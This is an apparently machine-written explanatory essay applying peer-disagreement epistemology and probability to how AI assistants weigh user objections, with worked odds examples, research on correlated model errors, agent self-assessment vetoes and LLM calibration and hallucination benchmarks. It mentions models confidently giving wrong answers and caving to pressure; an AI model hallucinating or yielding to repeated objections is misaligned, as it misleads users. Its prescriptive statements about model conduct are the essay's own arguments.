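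Another way to keep both beliefs is to accept that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable opinion. Kelly thinks that two people whose confidence differs only slightly, with one at 70% and the other just below, could both be reasonable and have no need to change. Christensen tests this idea with two doctors who disagree over a diagnosis. One is 65% confident in the simpler theory, and the other is 65% confident in its rival, which fits the data a little better. The first theory calls for an extremely painful treatment. It would be hard for the first doctor to go ahead with that treatment while telling the patient that the colleague's opinion is just as well supported. Small differences in confidence may be harmless, but not when a decision depends on them.

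### Does the advice to give way defeat itself?

Conciliatory views ask people to move towards their peers' opinions when they disagree, while steadfast views let them hold firm. Weatherson observes that philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself. It seems to follow that its supporters should become less confident in it. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, someone who holds a conciliatory view should apparently give it up on meeting a peer who is committed to a steadfast one. The problem is practical, since *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) reports that the response to conciliationism has been largely negative. Christensen told 3:16 AM that he was much less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all excellent epistemologists accepted it, but probably still a little more confident than the view allows.

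Elga replied in a later paper that a conciliatory view should make an exception for itself. He compares it with a consumer magazine that rates both toasters and other consumer magazines. If the magazine recommends one toaster but also tells readers to follow a rival that recommends another, its advice is contradictory. To be consistent, it must rank its own advice first. Elga argues that any fundamental rule for forming beliefs must do the same, so the exception isn't special pleading. The exception removes the contradiction, but many able philosophers have studied the arguments for conciliation and found them unconvincing, and the exception doesn't explain why they are wrong.

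A related objection is that equal weight would leave people with hardly any opinions about politics, religion or philosophy, since they have intelligent friends on every side. Elga answers that people in these disputes often don't regard their opponents as peers. Someone who disagrees with a friend about abortion probably also disagrees with them about many connected moral questions, and so already thinks the friend's judgment in this area is poor. This answer lets people keep more of their opinions, but it comes close to what Independence forbids. If people can stop treating someone as a peer because they disagree about enough related questions, they can shield a whole set of mistaken beliefs from criticism.

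### When is a user a model's peer?

In most of these cases, the two people are assumed to be equals and to know it. An assistant is rarely in that position. Elga offers no general method for judging an adviser's ability, because the answer differs so much between weather forecasters, dentists and gossipy neighbours. In a chat, judging the user's ability is often the hardest part of the problem, because the model may have no information about how often the user has been right before or whether they are tired.

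Reliability also varies by subject, so the same user can be more reliable than the model on one question and less reliable on the next. Users generally know far more than the model about their own lives and work, such as which medicines they take, what their manager asked for, or whether a program crashed when they ran it. The model usually has no independent evidence about these things, so it has no judgment of its own to defend. But if a user writes that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and that ibuprofen is safe to take with it, the model should accept that they take warfarin and challenge the claim about ibuprofen, because the combination can cause serious bleeding.

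*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) applies the study of disagreement to the people who develop AI systems and label their data. It points out that settling labellers' disputes by majority vote can discard the opinions of those who know most about the subject. An assistant that gave every user's opinion the same fixed weight would make a similar mistake.

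In the finance minister case, the model and the user probably have different evidence, since the user may have seen news from after the training cutoff. Kelly treats this kind of disagreement separately. When two people with equally good eyesight see different horses win, each learns something new from the other's report, so they should suspend judgment even on the total evidence view. The equal weight and total evidence views therefore differ little in the minister's case. What the user has read matters much more than whether the model reasoned well from its training data.

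Arithmetic is different because both sides can work from the same numbers. A model that is very good at multiplication is more reliable than most people working in their heads, but probably not more reliable than someone reading the answer from a calculator. The model can't tell from the message "It's 418" which kind of user sent it. Elga's rule depends on the circumstances of the disagreement, so the model should consider how often users who object to an answer like this are right, which may differ from how often users are right in general. Some people object because they have checked, while others have mistyped a digit or want to see whether the model will give in. Repeating the objection adds very little evidence. Kelly stresses that opinions count as separate evidence only if people reached them independently, and a user who writes "It's 418" three times has offered only one opinion.

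The horse-race argument warns against a model using its own answers to estimate how often users are wrong when they disagree with it. If the model always sided with itself, it would count them wrong every time. Researchers can get a useful figure by testing the model and its users on questions with known answers. Within a single conversation, the best evidence about a stranger is often their working. If a user writes 17 × 4 = 78, the model can see exactly how they got 418.

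Sometimes a user is the model's peer. An engineer might dispute a model's answer to a long calculation about a bridge and send their own complete calculation. If the model can't find a mistake in either version and has no reason to think it is better at this kind of problem, it is in the same position as Ana with her $43. It should treat the two answers as about equally likely and look for a third way to do the calculation.

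## How much weight should a contrary opinion get?

Two equals who disagree should treat their answers as about equally likely to be right, but most sources that contradict a model are better or worse than it at answering the question. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much each source should change the model's confidence. The calculation combines how likely the model's answer was to be right, judged before anyone objected, with how likely the objection would be if the answer were right compared with if it were wrong.

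### The odds rule

Suppose a model is asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a parliament passed a certain bill. It answers yes, with a level of confidence at which it gets such questions right 80% of the time. Another source, which is right 70% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the model, answers no.

Out of 1,000 questions like this, the model would be right on 800, and the source would contradict it on 30% of those, or 240. The model would be wrong on the other 200, and the source would contradict it on 70% of those, or 140. The model would therefore be right in 240 of the 380 disagreements, or 63%, so it should become less confident but keep its answer.

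Odds give the same result faster. The odds on an answer are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so 80% is 4 to 1. According to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the chance that the model is right after an objection is proportional to 0.8 × 0.3, and the chance that it is wrong is proportional to 0.2 × 0.7. Dividing one by the other gives the odds rule:

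new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one answer is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. Here it is 0.3 divided by 0.7, or 3/7. Multiplying the original odds of 4 by 3/7 gives odds of 12/7, which is 63% again. The table shows how a model's 80% confidence changes when sources of different reliability contradict it.

| Reliability of the source | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New confidence |
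|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 70% | 3/7 | 12 to 7 | 63% |
| 80% | 1/4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 1/9 | 4 to 9 | 31% |

When there are two options and one independent source disagrees with the model, the model should switch whenever the source's reliability is higher than its own confidence. A model that is 80% confident should therefore switch if the source is right 90% of the time. If the source is right 80% of the time, the model's confidence falls to 50%, which is what the equal weight view recommends for peers.

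The same objection can affect a model's confidence in some answers much more than in others. If a model is 99.9% sure that 17 × 24 is 408, its odds are 999 to 1. Giving full weight to an objection with a likelihood ratio of 1/9 cuts them to 111 to 1, so the model is still 99.1% sure.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, work out how much a source's answer should change a model's beliefs when a question has four options. They assume that the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The odds on the option it names should then be multiplied by 3r/(1 − r). A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so the factor is 1 and the odds should not change, but the small models they tested moved towards the named option anyway. For a source that is right 70% of the time, the factor is 7.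 If a model gives option A a probability of 80% and splits the other 20% evenly between B, C and D, and this source names B, then B should rise from about 7% to 33% and A should fall to 57%.

These results depend on knowing how reliable the source is. An agent that consults the same advisers many times can learn this by finding out whether they were right, but an assistant talking to a stranger gets no such feedback. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes an agent that predicts whether an adviser will be right, then corrects its estimate by a fraction v/(1 + v) of the error, where v measures how uncertain the estimate still is. When v is 1, it corrects half the error, and when v has shrunk to 0.1, it corrects an eleventh. As the experimenters fed six advisers more misleading information, the agent's estimates fell along with the advisers' accuracy, though the two didn't match exactly.

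Users seem to want models to tell good sources from bad ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 American users, and most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, as the odds rule implies. The 13 models in the study barely did so. Most users also agreed that a model whose answer is correct should keep it when conflicting information arrives, but no rule can guarantee this. A model that is 80% confident and happens to be right should still switch when a source that is 90% reliable contradicts it, because it can't tell this case from others that look the same, and in those cases switching is right more than twice as often as staying.

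### Sources that make the same mistakes

If two independent 70% sources both contradict the model, it should apply the likelihood ratio twice. Its odds fall from 4 to 36/49, or 42%, so it should switch, even though neither source alone would be enough. But if the second source simply copied the first, it would have given the same answer whether or not that answer was right. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the model's confidence should stay at 63%. If the second source copies half the time and otherwise judges for itself, the model's confidence should fall to 57%. Two news sites that name the same finance minister may both have taken the name from one press release, in which case they count as one source.

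When sources are independent and equally reliable, only the margin between the two sides matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If the vote is 8 to 6, that chance drops to 84.5%. Six votes on each side cancel out, and the remaining two give odds of 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, that the majority is right.

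AI models' errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula treats n judges with an average correlation of c as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent votes. The nine judges were therefore worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they had been independent.

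Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of four-option questions, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on those questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time.

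How often mistaken sources choose the same wrong option makes a large difference when several sources name the same alternative. In the four-option example, suppose that two sources, each right 70% of the time, both name B. If mistaken sources choose among the wrong options at random, two of them would rarely choose the same one, so the model's confidence in A should fall from 80% to 19%. If two mistaken sources choose the same wrong option 87% of the time, the model's confidence should fall only to 37%.

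A model may also share errors with the source that contradicts it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two judges are wrong together. If their error rates are a and b, and the correlation between their errors is c, the rate is

ab + c√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The model in the two-option example is wrong 20% of the time and the source 30%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6% of questions, and agreement between them should raise the model's confidence from 80% to 90%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.33, both are wrong on 12% of questions, and agreement should raise it only to 84%.

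Shared mistakes have the opposite effect on disagreement. Only the model is now wrong on 8% of questions and only the source on 18%, so the model is right in 69% of disagreements, up from 63%. This happens because sharing mistakes removes a larger share of the better judge's errors from the cases where they disagree. If the source were more reliable, the model would have to defer to it more, and if they were equally reliable, the model would still be right in 50% of disagreements.

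Consulting a model from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal states whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. If three other models all name the former finance minister, one user who has read this morning's news can reasonably outweigh them.

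### "Are you sure?" as evidence

Some objections offer neither an alternative nor a reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure messages, which express disagreement without new information, from evidence messages, which add relevant information such as a reference note. "Are you sure?" contains no information about the original question, but the fact that the user asked may still be evidence.

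Suppose that users ask "Are you sure?" after 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.3, or one third, so a model that is 80% confident in its answer should drop to 57% when a user asks. Users carry on without asking after 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so the model's confidence should rise slightly, from 80% to 84%, when a user doesn't ask.

If users ask after every answer, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model should stay 80% confident. The same is true if they ask after a fifth of right answers and a fifth of wrong ones. How much its confidence should drop depends on how much more often users ask after wrong answers than after right ones, and the model can't tell that from the wording of the question.

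Researchers often test models by challenging every answer. The question is then no evidence of whether the answer is right, but the model may not detect that it is being tested. If half of its conversations were such tests and half were with the users described above, it would get the question after 55% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, and its confidence should fall from 80% to 77%.

If the model is 99.9% sure the answer is 408, its confidence should fall only to 99.7%, even with users who ask selectively. When it can't recheck an answer or look it up, it should report somewhat less confidence but usually keep the same answer, since the user has given it no reason to prefer another.

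### How people weigh advice

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees someone else's estimate and may revise their own. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the adviser that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

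Someone who starts at 600 km, hears 700 km and settles on 630 km has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

If the participant's and adviser's errors are independent and neither person tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the adviser's estimate is s²/(s² + a²), where s is the typical size of the participant's errors and a is the typical size of the adviser's. The weight should therefore be 0.5 if they are equally accurate, and 0.8 if the adviser's errors are half as large as the participant's.

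People usually move less than this. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. An earlier review had put it at 0.2 to 0.3, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025). The true average may be below 0.39, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were less likely to be published. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

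Participants gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers whose descriptions suggested good advice, 0.37 to those with neutral descriptions and 0.32 to those whose descriptions suggested poor advice. The order is right, but the difference between neutral and poor advisers was not statistically reliable.

An average weight on advice below 0.5 is only a mistake if the advisers were as good as the participants. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) based artificial advisers on each participant's own record, so that the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an adviser's judgment and confidence, and answered again. They gave the advice a weight of 0.36. It still raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%. But when an adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate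 than they were, participants' final accuracy was 12 points below what the best use of the advice would have achieved.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes one proposed explanation for why people underweight advice, which is that they can see their own reasons but not the adviser's. Another is that they stay too close to the first number they thought of. Ignorance of the adviser's ability doesn't fully explain the bias, because it persisted when Zonca and colleagues told participants how accurate they and the adviser were. Yaniv et al. (2012) report that people also give other opinions about the same total weight however many there are. That would be right if the advisers had all copied one another, but it wastes a lot of information when they are independent.

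Weight of advice suits estimates that can be averaged, but many of an assistant's answers can't be. Two different names for a finance minister have no midpoint, and averaging 408 and 418 gives 413, which neither calculation supports and which is certainly wrong. On such questions the model should adjust its confidence by degrees but either keep its answer or change it. Even for estimates, an average weight can mislead, because some participants may split the difference while others pick one of the two numbers, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. A group in which 39% adopt the advice and 61% ignore it has the same average as one in which everybody moves 39% of the way toward it.

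### When the objection comes from the model's own review

A contrary opinion can also come from an AI agent's assessment of its own reasoning. Developers can have the agent withdraw any conclusion that fails this assessment. Agolli calls this rule a veto and argues that it can make an agent worse, even when the agent's self-assessments are usually right. Without a veto, the agent might keep a conclusion that it judges unjustified. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia and often regard it as irrational, but Agolli argues that it can result from the agent doing something well.

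In Agolli's main example, an agent studies the code of a software library and correctly reasons that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, without identifying any error. Suppose the evaluator gives 1,000 such warnings and 900 are accurate. The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps, loses a point for each unsound one it keeps, and scores nothing for those it gives up.

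An agent that always defers to the warning scores 0, while one that always keeps its conclusion gains 100 points and loses 900, for a score of −800. So an agent with no other information should defer.

Suppose the agent has an internal signal, perhaps a kind of confidence, that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, and scores +50.

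The odds rule explains why this works. After the warning, the odds that a conclusion is sound are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Keeping it is the better choice only if the odds are better than even, so the signal has to be more than 9 times as common in sound cases as in unsound ones. This signal is 19 times as common, which raises the odds to 19 to 9, a 68% chance that the conclusion is sound. The threshold of 9 depends on the penalty for mistakes. If keeping an unsound conclusion lost three points instead of one, the threshold would be 27, which is higher than 19, so the agent should defer.

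Agolli then gives the agent a self-assessment made without access to this signal but with some other information, such as the result of an imperfect check on one step of the reasoning. The 1,000 cases divide as follows.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment's check | Sound conclusions | Unsound conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
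| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment approves a conclusion when its check is favourable and rejects it otherwise. It approves 40 sound conclusions and rejects 880 unsound ones, so it is right 920 times out of 1,000. Yet giving it a veto lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37. The agent had already given up every conclusion that lacked the signal, so the veto affects only the 101 conclusions that the agent kept and the self-assessment rejected. Of those, 57 were sound. Most of the self-assessment's correct judgments are in cases where the agent agrees with it, and it is wrong more often than not when they disagree.

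The agent shouldn't ignore its self-assessment, though. Of the conclusions it keeps, 39 pass the self-assessment and 101 fail. Only 1 of the 39 is unsound, compared with 44 of the 101. Suppose that the agent also gains a point for reporting a sound conclusion to others and loses a point for reporting an unsound one, and that it can check for certain whether a conclusion is sound before reporting it, which deducts 0.2 points. Reporting all 101 failed conclusions unchecked would score 13 points, while checking them first would score 36.8. For the 39 that passed, checking would reduce the score from 37 to 30.2. The agent therefore does best by keeping the failed conclusions rather than withdrawing them, and checking them before it tells anyone.

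The disagreement doesn't show which side needs fixing. In Agolli's contrasting example, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment is correctly negative, and the agent should withdraw the conclusion. Rewarding an agent for agreeing with its self-assessment would not distinguish this case from the software one, and the agent could earn the reward by learning to approve whatever it had already concluded. Agolli proposes that a self-assessment should be able to force withdrawal only if there is evidence that using it improves the agent's judgment on the conclusions it would otherwise keep. A simpler remedy, where possible, is to include the signal in the self-assessment's input. The self-assessment would then put the disputed conclusions at 57 in 101, just better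 than even, and the conflict would disappear.

Agolli chose the numbers to show that such an agent is possible, and assumed that keeping a wrong conclusion does as much harm as keeping a right one does good, that sound conclusions are true and unsound ones false, that the self-assessment approves anything more likely sound than not, and that checking takes little effort and is always accurate. The argument also needs an agent whose internal signal still separates sound from unsound reasoning after a credible warning, and whose self-assessment can't use that signal. Researchers have found internal signals that help predict whether a model's answer is correct, but a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. No study has shown that any current system meets both conditions, so before letting an agent overrule its own self-assessment, a developer would have to test it on cases where it has received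 a warning and the correct answer is known.

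## Do language models know when they are right?

The odds rule starts from a model's confidence in its own answer, so it gives bad results when that confidence is wrong. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answers to yes-or-no questions but gets only 60% of them right. When an independent source that is right 70% of the time contradicts one of these answers, the rule gives the answer a 63% chance of being right, so the model keeps it. Its actual chance is 39%, so the model should switch.

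### Four ways to read confidence

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the output probability of the letter B as the model's confidence in option B. Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers, because the model splits probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Researchers usually combine the probabilities of the words in the answer, for instance by taking the lowest. Many companies don't release output probabilities for their best models.

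A model's stated confidence, whether a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain", is itself generated text and may not match the model's output probabilities. A hybrid method shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true".

Models also pick their words partly at random, so researchers can ask the same question 30 times and count how often the same answer comes back. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that this measures how sure a model is, and that a model can be confidently wrong, for example when it names a finance minister who has since resigned.

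Researchers with access to a model's internal states can also train a probe on them. They mark a set of the model's answers right or wrong, and the probe learns to predict the marks. It can then score new answers.

### Calibrated but unable to discriminate

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. Model A reports 70% confidence in every answer. Model B reports 95% confidence in each right answer and 85% in each wrong one.

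Researchers calculate expected calibration error (ECE) by grouping answers with similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Model A's answers all fall in one group, with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Model B has a gap of 0.05 in a group of seven answers and 0.85 in a group of three, so its ECE is 0.29.

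The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Model A scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21, and Model B scores (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.85²)/10 = 0.22.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, because all of its pairs are ties. Model B scores a perfect 1.

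| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in right answers | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 70% | 85% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but Model B's confidence is far more useful. A developer who had tested Model B on enough questions would know that its answers are right when it reports 95% confidence and wrong when it reports 85%, and could have it defend only the answers it gives at 95%. This wouldn't work for Model A, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but here it is almost the same for two models with opposite faults.

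### Before and after preference training

In an early and influential study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration generally improved with size, but it got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely. The models were worse at judging answers they had written themselves. Without examples, they typically put the chance that such an answer was true near 50%, but they did better after seeing examples and several of their other attempts at the question.

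The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.69 on programming tasks and 0.61 on completing stories. On arithmetic, the predictions ranked problems well by whether the model would solve them, with an AUROC of 0.93, but the probabilities were poor, with a Brier score of 0.19. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well lowered the Brier score to 0.04.

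A model could predict which questions it will answer correctly by learning which ones are hard for everyone, without knowing anything about itself. To test whether this was the full explanation, Kadavath and colleagues compared two similarly capable models trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions drew on some self-knowledge.

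Most of these models had only learned to predict text. Developers turn such a model into an assistant partly through preference training, which rewards the replies that people prefer. This tends to concentrate probability on the replies that earn the most reward, so the output probabilities stop matching how often the model is right. Kadavath and colleagues found that their preference-trained models looked badly calibrated. They largely fixed the problem on three tests with a simple adjustment called temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities.

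Their models needed a temperature of 2.5, which turns 99% into 86% on a two-option question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o needed 4.1, which turns 99% into 75%. The drop from 99% to 75% matters when a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts the model, because an answer held at 99% falls to 92% and remains the more likely option, while one held at 75% falls to 25%.

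Temperature scaling corrects the size of a model's probabilities but does little to change how they rank its answers. If preference training had also damaged that ranking, temperature scaling could not restore it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause damage that adjusting the temperature could not repair.

### What internal states add

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes with other ways of measuring confidence in four small open models. On trivia questions, a probe of Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own true-or-false assessment and 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities. The differences were larger on mathematics, where the probe scored 0.92, the model's own assessment 0.60 and output probabilities 0.71. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, the probe's advantage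 over output probabilities was smaller, at 0.83 to 0.79.

The probe worked best when applied to the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia, the Mistral probe scored 0.85 at those words and 0.71 at the last word of the reply.

The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because only the probes learned from answers that the researchers had already marked. It shows that the internal states contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. The model often didn't use it, because when the researchers generated 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including ones where the model mostly wrote wrong answers.

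Probes have two weaknesses that matter for self-trust. A probe trained on one task rarely did better than output probabilities on another unless the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Probes were also much worse at detecting errors that a model repeats consistently. Across the four models, they identified questions to which a model gave more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer. Repeated sampling misses these consistent errors too, so they are the hardest to detect from a model's own confidence.

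### Does confidence affect what a model does?

Kumaran and colleagues asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options, and it got 63.7% right. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, declining to answer, which it chose 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round was a far better predictor of whether it would decline than the question's difficulty. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

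To test whether confidence was the cause, the experimenters changed it directly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's internal states separately over 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model processed new questions. At the strongest settings, the model declined 7.0% of questions when they added the difference and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

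This is good evidence that something closely tied to confidence controls whether the model declines to answer, though it may not have been confidence alone. The experimenters chose the 50 questions by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in the option to decline, so the pattern could also have contained some general readiness to answer.

GPT-4o also made poor use of its confidence. It declined more than half the questions, but this raised its accuracy on the questions it answered only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The researchers reported an AUROC of 0.90 for its adjusted output probabilities. Even with an AUROC of 0.80, declining the same number of questions, starting with the least confident answers, would have raised accuracy to roughly 85%, assuming that confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers.

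*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become more cautious as the penalty for mistakes rises. A model gained one point for a right answer, lost a stated penalty of λ points for a wrong one and scored nothing for declining. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model's confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. Models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini almost never declined, even at the highest penalties. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

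The researchers then applied the formula themselves, using the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this reduced GPT-5-nano's average loss relative to the penalty from 0.69 to almost zero when penalties were high. But GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%, so a threshold of 91% or more would have made it decline most questions, and declining everything scores zero. The improvement therefore doesn't show that its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

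These results seem to conflict with the evidence that confidence drives a model's decision to decline, but the prompts were different. Kumaran and colleagues urged the models to be careful or, in a later test, told them how confident to be before answering. GPT-4o declined more often as the required confidence rose, and so did Gemma after the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt. Wang and colleagues left the models to work out the threshold from the penalty. Confidence may therefore influence which questions a model declines, while the wording of the prompt has more effect on how many it declines. A developer who wants an assistant to be careful with medical answers would do better to set a threshold, and preferably enforce it outside the model, than to tell the assistant that mistakes are serious.

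### What stated confidence measures

Stated confidence and output probabilities predict different things, so the choice between them matters. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to send it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, confidence stated in words had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Adjusted output probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80.

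Stated confidence predicted whether the model would send the answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across all the tests. Output probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that output probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision to send (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

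A model's stated confidence of 90% partly reflects its readiness to stand by its answer, which is close to self-trust itself. A developer who used stated confidence to decide which answers a model should defend would partly be telling it to defend answers it was already inclined to defend.

Stated confidence is sometimes the better measure, however. Kumaran also tested four models that reason before answering, and in four of seven comparisons, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than output probabilities did. Such a model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final one, so the probability of the last few words carries little information about any doubts along the way. Stated confidence still predicted the model's decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 tests. Stated confidence is often the only measure available for the leading assistants,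 since most reason first and many don't provide their output probabilities.

### How current models score

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models on a private test of 200 four-option questions. Someone who guessed every answer and always reported 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at its standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

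Calibration varied widely by subject. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on calculations. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident when recalling a particular word from a well-known book or working out where objects would end up after being moved. On questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, the better models reported about 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that.

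The wording of the question can also change how much confidence a model reports. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of three older models changed less with difficulty than people's does. Asking the models to answer as an expert or a layperson changed their confidence but not their accuracy. Asking for confidence separately, before the model answered, significantly reduced overconfidence, which fits with models being more confident in answers they can see.

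Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers newer models, with factual questions in six fields including law, health and software engineering. It adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores questions the model declines. Scores range from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored slightly above 0, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

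Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so its score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the launch of the earlier Claude Fable 5, notes that the model ranked first for recalling facts but 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

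A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model misjudges itself, because under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. About 87% of the answers Fable 5.2 chose to give were right. A model can also get a low rate by declining almost everything, so a low rate doesn't prove good judgment. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Anthropic's own tests show a similar trade-off. According to its system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

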